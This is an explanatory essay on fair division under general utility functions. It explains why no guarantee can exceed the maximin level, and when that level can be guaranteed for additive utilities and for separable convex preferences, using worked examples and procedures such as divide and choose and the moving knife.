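# Fair division under general utility functions: when the maximin level can be guaranteed to everyone

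## What is a fair guarantee, and why can none be higher than the maximin level?

Fair division is the study of how to split something among people who own it together and have equal claims to it. For example, heirs split an estate, colleagues split a year's teaching, and partners closing a business split its assets and debts. This is hard because people want different things, so a split into equal amounts may leave each person with a share that would suit someone else better. The mathematician Hugo Steinhaus began the modern subject in the 1940s with the problem of cutting a cake among people who value its parts differently, and economists have since worked on the same question for commodities, land and labour.

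In *Fair Allocation Rules*, the economist Thomson (2007) distinguishes two broad ways to judge a division. One compares people's shares with each other, usually by testing whether anyone would prefer someone else's share to her own. The other considers each person alone and sets a minimum for her welfare, which depends on her own preferences and the number of people sharing. This minimum is called a guarantee. It matters most to people who dislike risk and know little about the others, since they can work it out before anyone else has revealed a preference. We can find how high a guarantee can be by looking at a very old procedure.

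### Divide and choose

One person splits the stock in two, the other takes the part he prefers, and the divider keeps what is left. If the divider knows nothing about the chooser's taste, she may be left with the part she likes less, so it is prudent for her to make that worse part as good as possible. Its value to her is her maximin level, and whichever part he takes, she gets at least that much. The chooser always gets the part he likes better, so his worst case is a division whose better part is as bad as possible for him. The value to him of that better part is his minmax level.

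Budish (2008) introduced the term "maximin share" in *The Combinatorial Assignment Problem*, while looking for a fair way to allocate places in university courses. He defined it as what a divider can guarantee herself against adversaries. In one example, two people share a big diamond, a small diamond, a pretty rock and an ugly rock. A prudent divider pairs the big diamond with the ugly rock and the small diamond with the pretty rock, so her maximin share is the small diamond and the pretty rock.

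*Guarantees in Fair Division* (Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2022) gives an example in which Ann and Bob must divide exactly ten hours of some activity between them. To Ann, x hours are worth x(12 − x), which is highest at six hours and falls on either side. To Bob, x hours are worth x(x − 6). He likes ten hours best, but any amount between zero and six hours is worse for him than none, and three hours is the worst.

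If the smaller part is x, then x is at most 5 and the larger part is 10 − x. Ann values the larger part at (10 − x)(2 + x), which is 20 − 4x more than she values the smaller part. The smaller part is therefore her worse one, except at x = 5, where the two are equal. Its value to her rises with x and reaches 35 at x = 5. Her better part is worth 20 + x(8 − x), which is lowest, at 20, when x = 0. The larger part is also Bob's better one. The smaller part is worth most to him at x = 0, where its value is zero, and the value of the larger part falls steadily from 40 to −5 as x goes from 0 to 5.

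| | Maximin level | Division that yields it | Minmax level | Division that yields it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 35 | 5 and 5 hours | 20 | 0 and 10 hours |
| Bob | 0 | 0 and 10 hours | −5 | 5 and 5 hours |

If Ann divides, she offers two shares of five hours, and Bob ends up at −5. If Bob divides, he offers a share of zero hours and a share of ten, and Ann takes the ten hours, which are worth 20 to her. The chooser gets exactly the minmax level, while the divider does better than that. How well each person does therefore depends a good deal on their role, which is awkward for a procedure among people with equal rights.

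### The model

Bogomolnaia and Moulin assume little more than the problem requires. The stock is a bounded region of space with positive volume. It can represent a field, a cake, or several commodities placed side by side, with each one's volume representing its quantity. A share is any part of the region with a well-defined volume. It may be empty or made up of scattered pieces. A division among n people is a list of n shares that together cover the stock and whose overlaps have zero volume. Nobody may throw anything away, which matters when the stock includes tasks or debts. The stock has no indivisible parts, because a single point has no volume.

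Each person has a utility function u, which assigns a number u(S) to every share S and zero to the empty share. The only real restriction is continuity, which means that the difference in utility between two shares must shrink to zero as the volume belonging to exactly one of them shrinks to zero. This rules out someone for whom a plot is worthless at 499 square metres and worth its full price at 500, but the model covers nearly everyone else. A person may like some parts of the stock and loathe others, may want a moderate amount of something, and may disagree with her neighbours about what is good and what is bad.

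With n people the two levels are

Maxmin(u; n) = the largest value, over all divisions (S₁, …, Sₙ), of the smallest of u(S₁), …, u(Sₙ)

minMax(u; n) = the smallest value, over all divisions (S₁, …, Sₙ), of the largest of u(S₁), …, u(Sₙ)

The first is what a person gets if she makes the best division she can and then picks last. The second is what she gets if she picks first from the worst division anyone could put before her. (In the general model there may be no single division that reaches these values exactly, only divisions that come as close as one likes. Nothing below depends on the difference.)

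In this model the minmax level never exceeds the maximin level. For two people, this can be shown with a knife that sweeps across the stock, so that the part behind it grows from nothing to everything. The value of the part behind the knife minus the value of the part ahead goes from −u(stock) to +u(stock), so by continuity it is zero at some point. There, both parts have the same value, e. The worst part of this division is worth e, so the maximin level is at least e. The best part is also worth e, so the minmax level is at most e. The same argument works for n people because a division into n parts of equal value always exists, though this is much harder to prove. With indivisible things, the minmax level can be higher than the maximin level. When two people share a single diamond, for example, every division has a best part worth the diamond and a worst part worth nothing.

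Both levels depend only on how a person ranks shares, not on the numbers used to express the ranking. Moulin (2019), in the lecture slides *Guarantees in Fair Division*, contrasts this with the more familiar guarantee of one n-th of a person's utility for the whole stock, which has a clear meaning only for additive utilities, where the value of a share is the sum of the values of its parts. For example, Ann's utility for all ten hours is 20, and half of that is 10. Squaring all her utilities leaves her ranking unchanged, but the whole is now worth 400 and half of it is 200, so the guarantee rises from 10 to about 14 on the old scale. By contrast, her maximin level changes from 35 to 35², which is still her utility for five hours.

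### What counts as a guarantee

The preference domain D is the set of utility functions that people might have. A guarantee on D is a function Γ that assigns a welfare level Γ(u; n) to each utility function u in D and each number of people n, and it must satisfy two conditions.

The first condition is fairness, in the narrow sense that Γ is the same function for everyone. A person's guarantee depends on what she likes and how many people share, but not on who she is or what the others like. This rules out promising the whole cake to the eldest heir and nothing to the rest. The second condition is feasibility. For every profile (u₁, …, uₙ) of utility functions from D, there must be a division (S₁, …, Sₙ) with uᵢ(Sᵢ) ≥ Γ(uᵢ; n) for every person i. This rules out promising the whole cake to everyone.

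The division may depend on the entire profile, and normally does, but the level guaranteed to each person must not depend on the others' preferences. Babaioff and Feige (2022), in *Fair Shares*, use the same definition for indivisible goods and compare it to a contract. The allocator signs the same form with each participant, who fills in her own preferences, and feasibility means that the contracts can never contradict each other.

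### The upper bound

Now suppose that Γ is a guarantee on D, and take any u in D. One of the profiles that Γ has to cope with is the one in which all n people have this same utility function u. Feasibility says that some division (S₁, …, Sₙ) gives each of them at least Γ(u; n). Since they all judge by u, every one of the n shares in this division is worth at least Γ(u; n) according to u, and in particular the worst share is. But the worst share in any division is worth at most Maxmin(u; n), by the definition of the maximin level. Hence

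Γ(u; n) ≤ Maxmin(u; n).

In the example, nobody can guarantee Ann 36 in a two-person division, because the other person might have the same utility function, and no split of the ten hours would then give both of them more than 35.

The argument uses neither continuity nor divisibility, so the bound also holds for indivisible goods such as diamonds, as Babaioff and Feige prove. But the argument requires that two people could be identical. If everyone knew in advance that one of the two heirs cares only for chocolate and the other only for vanilla, each could be promised everything she wants, and the bound would fail. It also requires Γ to be the same function for everyone, since otherwise two people identical to Ann could have different promises.

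Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2024), in *Tight Guarantees in the Commons*, apply the same reasoning to joint production. Partners contribute efforts x₁, …, xₙ and divide the output W(x₁, …, xₙ). Suppose each partner is guaranteed at least g(x), where x is her own effort. If all n partners contribute the same effort x, their guaranteed shares cannot add up to more than W(x, …, x), so g(x) is at most W(x, …, x)/n. Bogomolnaia and Moulin call this bound the unanimity share.

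If the maximin level is feasible on D, it is the best guarantee for every utility function in D simultaneously. If it is not feasible, no best guarantee exists. To show this, Babaioff and Feige fix a stock of goods and a single utility function u, then promise the maximin level to anyone who has exactly this u and zero to everyone else. This is feasible because we can choose a division that attains the maximin level for u and give each person one part. It would be an absurd policy, but it satisfies both conditions, and the same can be done for any other utility function. A guarantee at least as high as all of these would have to equal the maximin level everywhere, which by assumption is impossible. So when the maximin level is not feasible, people with one taste can have a higher guarantee only if people with some other taste have a lower one, and there is no neutral way to choose among the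 resulting guarantees. For preferences over a divisible stock that are neither additive nor convex, Bogomolnaia and Moulin write in the 2026 revision of their paper that "almost nothing is known" about the guarantees that nobody can improve.

Whether the maximin level can be guaranteed therefore depends on the domain D. A guarantee on D is also a guarantee on any subset of D, because fewer profiles have to be satisfied, and levels that were infeasible on D may be feasible on the subset. The upper bound does not change, since Maxmin(u; n) depends only on u and n. If D contains a single utility function, everybody is identical and the maximin level is trivially feasible. Each further kind of preference adds profiles and may make that level infeasible.

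### Securing a guarantee without trusting anyone

Feasibility means only that a suitable division exists. An arbiter who knew everyone's utility function could find it, but the people involved may have no such arbiter, or may not want to tell him their utility functions. A second notion, implementation, does not need an arbiter. A rule implements a level γ for a person if she has a strategy that gives her a share worth at least γ to her whatever the others do, even if they are greedy, spiteful or mistaken. The strategy may depend on her own preferences, the stock, the number of people and the domain. In divide and choose, the divider's safe strategy is to make her maximin division, and the chooser's is to take the part he likes best. A person who does not yet know which role she will have can count on the lower of the two levels, the minmax level. This level is a guarantee in the full sense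 for any number of people.

The two notions are closely related. If a rule gives everyone a safe strategy for the level Γ(u; n), then Γ is feasible, because the division that results when everyone plays safe meets all the levels. Conversely, if Γ is feasible and some procedure collects reports of people's utility functions and always returns a division that meets the reported levels, then reporting honestly is a safe strategy. Babaioff and Feige add that strategic behaviour does not undermine this guarantee, since in any equilibrium in which each person settles on one definite report, she does at least as well as she would by reporting honestly. Divide and choose is attractive because it needs much less information, since the divider reveals only one cut and the chooser only one choice.

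A guarantee is a lower bound on what people get, and a poor prediction of what they will get. A divider who cares only for chocolate plays safe by putting half the chocolate in each part. But if she knows that the chooser cares only for vanilla, she can put all the chocolate in one part and all the vanilla in the other, and keep all the chocolate.

### Four domains

The four domains below differ in how much they assume about people's preferences.

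| Domain | Assumption | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | The value of a share is the sum of the values of its parts, some of which may be negative. | Farmland whose worth is so much per square metre, varying with the soil |
| Separable and convex | Only the amounts of finitely many uniform commodities matter, and a mixture of bundles is never worse than the worst of them. | Flour and eggs for people who bake, or teaching hours for someone with an ideal load |
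| Monotone | A larger share is never worse for anyone, or never better for anyone. | Building land, where extra ground does no harm but two half-plots may not add up to a house; or snow to clear |
| General | A small change of share makes a small change of utility, and nothing more. | The assets and debts of a partnership that is closing down |

Additive utility and separable convex utility are the two classic cases in which everyone can have the maximin level. In the monotone and general domains, this can fail with only two people. Ann's preferences over hours are convex. Bob's are not, because he likes five hours less than either none or ten, and five is an even mixture of the two.

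## Why can everyone with additive utility be given the maximin level?

A person has additive utility if she can put a price on every spot in the stock and values a share at the total of the prices inside it. If f(x) is her value per unit of volume at the point x, her utility for a share S is

u(S) = ∫_S f(x) dx.

The density f may be negative. Suppose a farmer values good soil at 3 per square metre, stony ground at 1, and a polluted strip that she would have to clean up at −2. A field with 100 square metres of good soil, 50 of stony ground and 20 of the polluted strip is worth 300 + 50 − 40 = 310 to her. The absolute value of f must not exceed some bound M. Two shares that differ by a volume v then differ in utility by at most Mv, so additive utility meets the continuity requirement of the general model.

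If a person has additive utility u, the values of the shares in any division add up to u(stock), the value of the whole. The person's proportional share is one n-th of u(stock).

### Minmax level, maximin level and proportional share coincide

Bogomolnaia and Moulin prove this in a few lines. Since the n shares of a division are worth u(stock) in total, their average value is the proportional share. The best of them is worth at least the average and the worst at most the average. This is true of every division, including the one that makes the best share as bad as possible and the one that makes the worst share as good as possible. Therefore

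Maxmin(u; n) ≤ u(stock)/n ≤ minMax(u; n).

With indivisible things, such as a single diamond for two people, the inequalities can be strict. But a person can always divide a divisible stock into n shares of equal value to her, and that value must be the average. The maximin level is at least this value and the minmax level is at most this value, so all three numbers are equal.

With additive utility, the sweeping knife from the two-person case also gives such a division for any number of people. As the knife moves across the stock, the value of the part behind it must equal u(stock)/n at some point, even if that value rises and falls. The person dividing the stock cuts there and repeats the step on the rest, which is worth n − 1 proportional shares.

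So when two people have additive utility, the divider and the chooser can each guarantee themselves half the value of the whole, and neither role is safer than the other.

### Lyapunov's theorem

Shares that one person values equally usually differ in value for someone else, so we still need to show that everyone can have her proportional share at the same time. The quickest proof uses a theorem that Aleksei Lyapunov published in 1940.

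Take m people with additive utilities u₁, …, uₘ, and any two shares A and B. Lyapunov's theorem says that for every number t between 0 and 1 there is a share C with

uᵢ(C) = t·uᵢ(A) + (1 − t)·uᵢ(B) for every person i.

For t = 1/2, everyone values C exactly halfway between A and B. We can come close to this by keeping whatever A and B have in common, slicing the rest of both into very thin strips, and keeping every second strip. Neighbouring strips are nearly alike, so each person values the kept strips at about half the total for all the strips, whatever her tastes. By the theorem, some share is exactly halfway for everyone.

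*A Unified Theory of Scale* (2026) gives a proof that allows negative densities, following a 1966 argument by Joram Lindenstrauss. It starts from fractional shares, which give a person some fraction g(x), between 0 and 1, of each spot x. Half of A plus half of B is a fractional share, and it has the right value for everyone. The proof considers the collection of all fractional shares with these same values. If one of them, g, lies strictly between 0 and 1 on a region of positive volume, that region can be cut into m + 1 pieces and the fraction adjusted slightly on each. There are m + 1 adjustments and only m people's values to hold constant, so some combination of adjustments, not all zero, leaves every value unchanged. Reversing these adjustments also leaves the values unchanged, so g is the midpoint of two other members of the collection. But by the Krein–Milman theorem, a general result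 about convex sets, at least one member is not the midpoint of two others. That member must be 0 or 1 almost everywhere, which makes it an ordinary share.

The proof requires that any region with value can be cut. If the stock were seven equal coins, a person could have three sevenths or four sevenths of it, but not half. Dai and Feinberg (2011), in *Extension of Lyapunov's Convexity Theorem to Subranges*, state this condition as the absence of atoms, which are indivisible lumps of value. The number of utilities must also be finite, which it is whenever finitely many people share.

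To divide a stock among n people, let A be the whole stock, B the empty share and t = 1/n. By the theorem, some part of the stock is worth exactly 1/n of the whole to every person. We give this part to one of them, apply the theorem to the remaining stock and people with t = 1/(n − 1), and continue until everyone has a share. Each person then values her own share at exactly 1/n of the whole, which is her proportional share. She values everyone else's share equally, though a guarantee doesn't require this. The proportional share is therefore feasible for all profiles of additive utilities, and because it equals the maximin level, no guarantee can be higher.

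### Last diminisher and moving knife

Lyapunov's theorem doesn't show how to find the shares, and it assumes that everyone's densities are known. Procedures without these limitations already existed. While hiding in occupied Poland during the Second World War, Steinhaus asked his students Stefan Banach and Bronisław Knaster to extend divide and choose to more than two people. They came up with the procedure now known as the last diminisher.

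The people take turns in a fixed order. The first cuts a slice from the cake. Each of the others may then trim it, and any trimmings go back to the cake. Whoever was the last to cut or trim the slice must take it and leave. The rest start again with what remains, and the last two use divide and choose.

To guarantee her proportional share, a person who cuts first cuts a slice she values at exactly one n-th of the cake. If someone else cuts the slice and she values it at more than one n-th, she trims it to exactly that, and otherwise she leaves it alone. If she ends up with the slice, she has her proportional share. If someone else takes it, she values it at no more than one n-th, so the remainder is worth at least (n − 1)/n of the cake to her. Only n − 1 people now share it, so an equal part is still worth at least one n-th of the original cake to her. The same reasoning applies in every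 later round.

Consider a cake 12 centimetres long whose left half is chocolate and right half vanilla. Three people value it as follows.

| | Value per cm of chocolate | Value per cm of vanilla | Whole cake | Proportional share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 1 | 1 | 12 | 4 |
| Dev | 2 | 0 | 12 | 4 |
| Erin | 0 | 2 | 12 | 4 |

Carla goes first and cuts off the 4 centimetres at the left end. This slice is worth 8 to Dev, who trims it to 2 centimetres. Erin does not care for chocolate and does not trim the slice further, so Dev takes it, and it is worth 4 to him. Carla values the remaining 10 centimetres at 10 and cuts them in the middle, at the 7-centimetre mark. Erin chooses the right-hand part, which is all vanilla and worth 10 to her, and Carla keeps the left-hand part, which is worth 5 to her.

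*Counterexamples in the Theory of Fair Division* (Hill and Morrison, 2008) starts from a continuous version that Lester Dubins and Edwin Spanier described in 1961. A knife moves slowly over the cake, and the first person to call out gets the slice behind it. The others continue with the rest. The safe strategy is to call as soon as the slice is worth one n-th of the cake, or in later rounds an equal share of what remains. With the knife starting on the left, Dev calls at 2 centimetres. In the second round, Carla waits for a slice worth 5, which she has at 7 centimetres, and Erin waits for one worth 6, which she would have at 9. Carla calls first, and the result is the same as before.

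If the knife starts on the right, Erin calls when it has covered 2 centimetres of vanilla, worth 4 to her. Carla takes the next 5 centimetres, worth 5 to her, and Dev is left with 5 centimetres of chocolate, worth 10 to him. The direction of the knife therefore determines which of Dev and Erin does better, though nobody gets less than 4 either way.

All three can also have more than 4 at once. If Dev takes the first 3 centimetres, Carla the next 5 and Erin the last 4, they get 6, 5 and 8. Dubins and Spanier proved that n people can always each get more than one n-th of the cake's value if their utilities are nonnegative and additive, the whole cake is scaled to the same value for everyone, and at least two people's utilities differ. If all the utilities are identical, they can't all get more than one n-th.

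As in divide and choose, a person can gain by knowing the others' tastes. If Dev had known that Carla would not call before the 4-centimetre mark, he could have waited until just before it and taken a slice worth almost 8. Rules under which everyone does best by acting honestly are harder to design.

Hill and Morrison also describe a cake on which the knife can fail. If all the value lies in an infinitely thin layer of frosting on top and a horizontal knife comes down from above, everyone calls at the first instant and at most one of them can be satisfied, although a vertical knife would have worked. This can't happen if everyone's value has a density per unit of volume, because a layer without volume then has no value, so the knife works from every angle.

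### When part of the stock is a burden

The last diminisher works only if trimming a slice never makes it better for anyone. Suppose a slice is worth 3 to Carla because it contains good cake worth 5 and a burnt corner worth −2. Her proportional share is 4, so she leaves the slice alone. Dev then trims off the burnt corner and takes the rest, which is worth 5 to Carla. The remaining cake, including the corner, is worth 7 to her, and half of that is 3.5, less than her proportional share. Bogomolnaia and Moulin therefore consider both the last diminisher and the moving knife badly suited to a mixed stock.

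For additive utility, though, the moving-knife procedure works after a small change. Each person first says whether she would rather have the whole stock or nothing. Anyone who prefers nothing has a negative proportional share, so she can leave with an empty share. At most n people remain to divide the stock, so each of them is due at least as much as before. The knife now works for them even if they dislike some parts of the stock. The value of the growing slice starts at zero and changes continuously, so anyone who has not yet called still values the slice at less than her target, and therefore values the rest at more than the others' portion of the total.

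If everyone prefers nothing to the stock, it must still be divided among them. The slice begins as the whole stock and shrinks. Each person's value for it starts at u(stock), which is below her proportional share, u(stock)/n. The first person for whom the slice's value rises to her proportional share takes it. The others still value the slice at less than their proportional shares, so they value what remains at more than n − 1 of those shares. They then repeat the procedure with what remains, starting by asking whether they would like to have all of it.

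### Subadditive utility

Additivity means that a parcel adds the same value whatever its owner already has. Dall'Aglio and Maccheroni (2007), in *Disputed Lands*, object that a stretch of coast is worth more to a country without a coastline than to one that already has one. Maintenance costs may also make each extra parcel worth less than the last.

Utility is subadditive if two shares that do not overlap are never worth more together than the sum of their separate values. In any division, the values of the n shares then add up to at least u(stock), so the best share is worth at least the proportional share. This holds in the worst division too, and hence

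u(stock)/n ≤ minMax(u; n).

The minmax level can be guaranteed to everyone with continuous utilities, so if those utilities are also subadditive, the proportional share can be guaranteed too, since it is no higher. But the proportional share may be lower than necessary. If four people divide one unit and one person's utility is the square root of the amount she gets, her proportional share is 1/4, which she reaches with a sixteenth of the unit. Her minmax level is 1/2, her utility from a quarter of the unit.

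Maccheroni and Marinacci (2003), in *How to cut a pizza fairly*, study a somewhat narrower class, in which a parcel never adds more value to a larger holding than to a smaller one. They also assume that more is never worse. They call such utilities concave and extend to them both existence theorems and procedures from earlier work on additive utility. In an earlier version, *How to cut a cake healthily* (2001), they state that the moving knife still works "unchanged".

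The moving-knife argument requires only that utility be subadditive. Suppose a person calls as soon as the slice is worth one n-th of the whole cake to her. Each slice that others have already taken was then worth at most that much to her. After k slices are gone, subadditivity implies that the rest is worth at least u(cake) minus the value of those k slices, which is at least (n − k)/n of u(cake). So there is always enough left for her to get one n-th of the cake's value, even if she comes last.

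Dall'Aglio and Maccheroni drop the assumption that more land is never worse, so they can include cases such as a contaminated field that lowers the value of a whole farm. They describe a person's utility for a share as its highest value under any of a set of development plans. Each plan's values are additive and make the whole land worth 1. Suppose a landowner can use her land for grazing or for holiday cottages. Under the grazing plan the eastern half is worth 0.8 and the western half 0.2, and under the cottage plan they are worth 0.3 and 0.7. Her utility is then 0.8 for the eastern half and 0.7 for the western half, which add up to more than her utility of 1 for the whole.

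Utilities of this form reduce easily to the additive case. We can pick one plan for each person and use Lyapunov's theorem to give everyone a share worth 1/n of the whole under their plan. People can then choose the best plan for the share they receive, so their actual utility is at least that high. Dall'Aglio and Maccheroni show more generally that people can have unequal entitlements, as long as these add up to the whole.

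Their approach also defines the proportional share in a way that does not depend on how one scales utility. It relies on people comparing parcels with fractional stakes, such as 20 percent of a family house. A person has her proportional share if she likes her parcel at least as much as a 1/n stake in the entire land. This only helps if she can make such comparisons, and if her preferences between holdings stay the same when all of them shrink by the same proportion or when the same stake in the whole land is added to each.

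### Superadditive utility

Utility is superadditive if two shares that do not overlap are never worth less together than the sum of their separate values. Economies of scale can have this effect. In any division, the values of the n shares now add up to at most u(stock), so the worst is worth at most the proportional share, and

Maxmin(u; n) ≤ u(stock)/n.

When the maximin level is below the proportional share, the proportional share cannot be guaranteed, because no guarantee can exceed the maximin level. For example, if four people divide one unit and each person's utility is the square of the amount she receives, the whole unit is worth 1 to each of them and the proportional share is 1/4. Each person needs half the unit to reach that share, so the four together would need two units, but only one is available.

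| Utility for an amount x | Proportional share (four people) | Amount that reaches it | Maximin level | Amount that reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √x | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| x | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| x² | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/16 | 1/4 |

All three utilities rank shares in the same way, since each of these people wants as much as possible. The maximin level is therefore worth a quarter of the stock to each of them, and dividing the stock into quarters provides it. Anyone whose utility is an increasing function of an additive one can likewise be treated as if her utility were additive, because both utilities rank shares in the same way and the maximin level depends only on the ranking. If people have subadditive or superadditive preferences that cannot be made additive in this way, it may be impossible to give everyone the maximin level, even though each person could secure it for herself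 as the divider.

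## Why does an equal split give everyone with convex preferences the maximin level?

Additive utility can describe someone who values land by the square metre, but not a baker who values flour more if she also has milk. To include such people, economists usually assume that the stock consists of a few commodities, each the same throughout. If people's preferences are also convex, dividing each commodity equally gives everyone the maximin level.

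### Separable utility

Bogomolnaia and Moulin fit commodities into their general model by cutting the stock into finitely many regions, one for each commodity. A utility function u is separable if the value of a share depends only on how much of each region the share contains:

u(S) = v(z₁, …, z_K), where z_k is the volume of the part of S that lies in region k.

The function v must be continuous. Someone with separable utility doesn't care which kilo of flour she gets, so we can describe her share by a bundle, the list of amounts z = (z₁, …, z_K), and the whole stock by the bundle ω. A division is then a list of n bundles that add up to ω.

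The function v may combine the amounts in any way. For example, suppose a pancake maker needs a litre of milk for every kilo of flour and has no other use for either. Her utility for x kilos of flour and y litres of milk is the smaller of x and y, which is separable in this sense. Economists often use "separable" more narrowly, for a sum of one term per commodity, as in *Approximating Competitive Equilibrium by Nash Welfare* (2024). *Competitive Allocation of a Mixed Manna* (2020) calls such sums "additively separable". The pancake maker's utility is not such a sum, because extra milk is worth something to her only if she has flour left over.

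### Convex preferences

In a diagram with flour on the horizontal axis and milk on the vertical axis, each point is a bundle. A person's preferences are convex if, for every bundle, the set of bundles she likes at least as much contains the straight line between any two of its points. A mixture of two bundles lies on the line between them, so it is never worse than the worse of the two.

The pancake maker has Leontief utility, min{x, y}, so the shaded region is everything above and to the right of a corner on the diagonal. With Cobb–Douglas utility, such as √(xy), a person wants both commodities but will accept less of one for more of the other. The region is bounded by a smooth curve that bulges towards the origin. When there is only one commodity, the diagram is a line, and preferences are convex if the shaded amounts always form a single interval. Ann, who values x hours of an activity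 at x(12 − x), has convex, single-peaked preferences. The amounts she likes at least as much as four hours are those between four and eight.

| Utility | Two bundles | Their values | Even mixture | Its value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leontief, min{x, y} | (4, 1) and (1, 4) | 1 and 1 | (2.5, 2.5) | 2.5 |
| Cobb–Douglas, √(xy) | (4, 1) and (1, 4) | 2 and 2 | (2.5, 2.5) | 2.5 |
| Single-peaked, x(12 − x) | 2 hours and 9 hours | 20 and 27 | 5.5 hours | 35.75 |

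Ann's case shows that convexity doesn't require more to be better. Thomson's definition of classical preferences includes that requirement, but Bogomolnaia and Moulin drop it. A lecturer may have an ideal combination of teaching and administration and like other combinations less the further they are from it. Her shaded regions are discs around the ideal point, and discs are convex. Someone who receives x euros and has to clear snow for y hours may have utility x − y², because each extra hour is more tiring than the last. These preferences are also convex, although one commodity is good and the other bad.

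### Averaging the shares

Take any person with separable utility and convex preferences, and any division of ω into bundles z₁, …, zₙ. Let m be her utility for the worst of them. All n bundles then belong to the set of bundles worth at least m to her. This set is convex, so it also contains their average, (z₁ + … + zₙ)/n. (The definition mentions only two bundles at a time, but we can build up the average of n bundles by mixing in one after another.) The bundles add up to ω however we divide the stock, so their average is always ω/n, which is the equal split. Therefore

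m ≤ v(ω/n).

Since this holds for every division, it holds for the one she would make for herself, and her maximin level is at most v(ω/n). The equal split is also a division, and its worst share is worth v(ω/n), so her maximin level is at least that much. Hence

Maxmin(u; n) = v(ω/n).

Suppose the pancake maker is one of three people who share 12 kilos of flour and 12 litres of milk. If the shares are (6, 2), (3, 3) and (3, 7), she values them at 2, 3 and 3. The equal split gives her 4 of each, which she values at 4, and no division makes all three shares worth more than 4 to her.

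Everyone can have the equal split at the same time, whatever their preferences, so the maximin level is feasible for every profile of convex preferences. It is also the best guarantee. No one has to reveal anything to get it, whereas the last diminisher procedure requires people to judge one slice after another. An organiser needs to know only the amounts to be divided and the number of people.

The equal split also gives much more protection than the chooser has in divide and choose. If the divider puts all the flour in one part and all the milk in the other, both parts are worthless to the pancake maker. Bogomolnaia and Moulin calculate the value of the equal split and the chooser's minmax level for two people who share one unit each of two goods, with utility scaled so that the two units together are worth 10. For someone with Leontief or Cobb–Douglas utility, the equal split is worth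 5 and the minmax level is 0. When one good can partly replace the other, as with the utility (5/2)(√x + √y)², the minmax level is 2.5, half the value of the equal split.

### The proof with a hyperplane

Bogomolnaia and Moulin use a hyperplane in their own proof that no division has a worst share better than an equal share. A hyperplane is a line when there are two commodities, a plane when there are three, and the higher-dimensional equivalent when there are more.

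If a person has convex preferences, the bundles she strictly prefers to the equal split form a convex region in the diagram. This region does not contain the equal split itself, so we can draw a straight line through the equal split with the whole region on one side. Every bundle on the line or on its other side is no better for her than the equal split.

In any division, the average of the shares is the equal split, which lies on the line. If all the shares were on the shaded side, their average would be too. So at least one share is on the line or the unshaded side, and that share is no better for her than the equal split.

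We can read the line as prices at which every bundle she prefers to the equal split costs more than the equal split. However the stock is divided into n shares, at least one share costs no more than the average. The equal split costs exactly the average, so she does not prefer that share to it. Suppose two people share 12 kilos of flour and 12 litres of milk, and one of them gets utility √(xy) from x kilos of flour and y litres of milk. The equal split gives her 6 of each. At one euro per kilo and per litre it costs 12 euros, and any bundle she prefers costs more, because √(xy) is never greater than (x + y)/2. The whole stock costs 24 euros, so in any division one of the two shares costs 12 euros or less, and she does not prefer that share to the equal split.

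Prices can be negative when people have too much of something. If Ann and another person had to divide 14 hours, an equal split would give each of them 7 hours, which is more than her ideal of 6. Every amount she prefers to 7 hours is smaller than 7, and any division includes a share of at least 7, so every division has a share she likes no better than 7 hours.

The proof only needs all the bundles a person prefers to the equal split to lie on one side of a hyperplane through it, which is a weaker condition than convexity. It therefore doesn't matter how she ranks the bundles that are worse than the equal split. But when more people share the same stock, the equal split is smaller, and her ranking of small bundles begins to matter.

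### Why both conditions matter

Separability makes it possible to average shares. Bundles are lists of numbers, so we can add two of them and halve the result, and we can always give someone the resulting bundle. The average of the left and right halves of a varied cake would be half of every spot, which we cannot give to anyone. With additive utilities, Lyapunov's theorem provides a real share that can replace this average, but with other utilities there may be none. One half of a field may be a vineyard and the other half a swamp, and Thomson remarks that equal division of a varied commodity such as land "has no economic meaning", even if we can measure its area.

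Two goods count as the same commodity only if nobody cares about the difference. If one person cares whether flour is white or wholemeal, we must treat the two as separate commodities and split each equally, even if the others can't tell them apart. This works as long as people make only finitely many distinctions.

An equal split gives each person the average of the shares in any division. Someone with convex preferences likes this average at least as much as the worst of those shares. Bob does not have convex preferences, because he likes five hours less than either none or ten.

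Convexity here is a property of how a person ranks bundles. The word is confusing because mathematicians also call a function convex if its graph curves upwards, as that of x² does. Someone whose utility for x kilos of flour is x² has convex preferences, since the amounts she likes at least as much as three kilos are all amounts from three upwards. The utility xy also represents convex preferences, since it ranks bundles exactly as √(xy) does, although doubling both amounts doubles √(xy) and quadruples xy. The utility x² + y² does not represent convex preferences, because the bundles (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both worth 1 and their even mixture is worth only 1/2.

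### Equal split as a floor

An equal split can be wasteful when people's tastes differ. Suppose Farid and Greta share 12 kilos of flour and 12 litres of milk. Farid mostly bakes bread, and his utility is x²y for x kilos of flour and y litres of milk. Greta mostly makes puddings, and her utility is xy². Both have convex preferences. If they split everything equally and Farid then gives Greta two litres of milk for two kilos of flour, both are better off.

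| | Equal split | Utility | After the trade | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farid (x²y) | 6 kg, 6 l | 216 | 8 kg, 4 l | 256 |
| Greta (xy²) | 6 kg, 6 l | 216 | 4 kg, 8 l | 256 |

After this trade, no further exchange can help one without hurting the other, so the division is efficient. Other efficient divisions also give both at least 216. At one extreme Farid gets 216 and Greta about 300, and at the other the roles are reversed. The guarantee ensures that each gets at least 216, but it doesn't determine how they should divide the gains from trade.

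Thomson uses the term "equal-division lower bound" for the requirement that everyone like her bundle at least as much as the equal split. He notes that some efficient division always meets it. One example is a division with the largest sum of utilities among all those that meet the bound. Any change that helped someone and hurt no one would also meet the bound and have a larger sum, so no such change exists. One well-known rule that always meets the bound lets people trade from the equal split at market prices. More simply, an organiser can hand out equal parts and then allow only trades that everyone involved accepts. Each person can then guarantee herself the maximin level by refusing every trade.

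Thomson avoids a common name for such divisions, "individually rational from equal division", because it implies that people are entitled to the equal split itself. The guarantee entitles Farid to a bundle he likes at least as much as 6 kilos and 6 litres, and that bundle need not contain 6 of either.

An equal split can be wasteful even with a single commodity if people have an ideal amount. Suppose two colleagues must share ten hours of work, and their ideals are three and eight hours. With five hours each, one has too much and the other too little, and both gain if two hours change hands. Thomson describes the uniform rule, which avoids this waste. If the ideals add up to more than the total, everyone gets her ideal amount or a common cap, whichever is smaller, and the cap is set so that the shares add up to the total. Here the cap is seven, and the colleagues work three and seven hours.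 If the ideals add up to less than the total, a common minimum replaces the cap.

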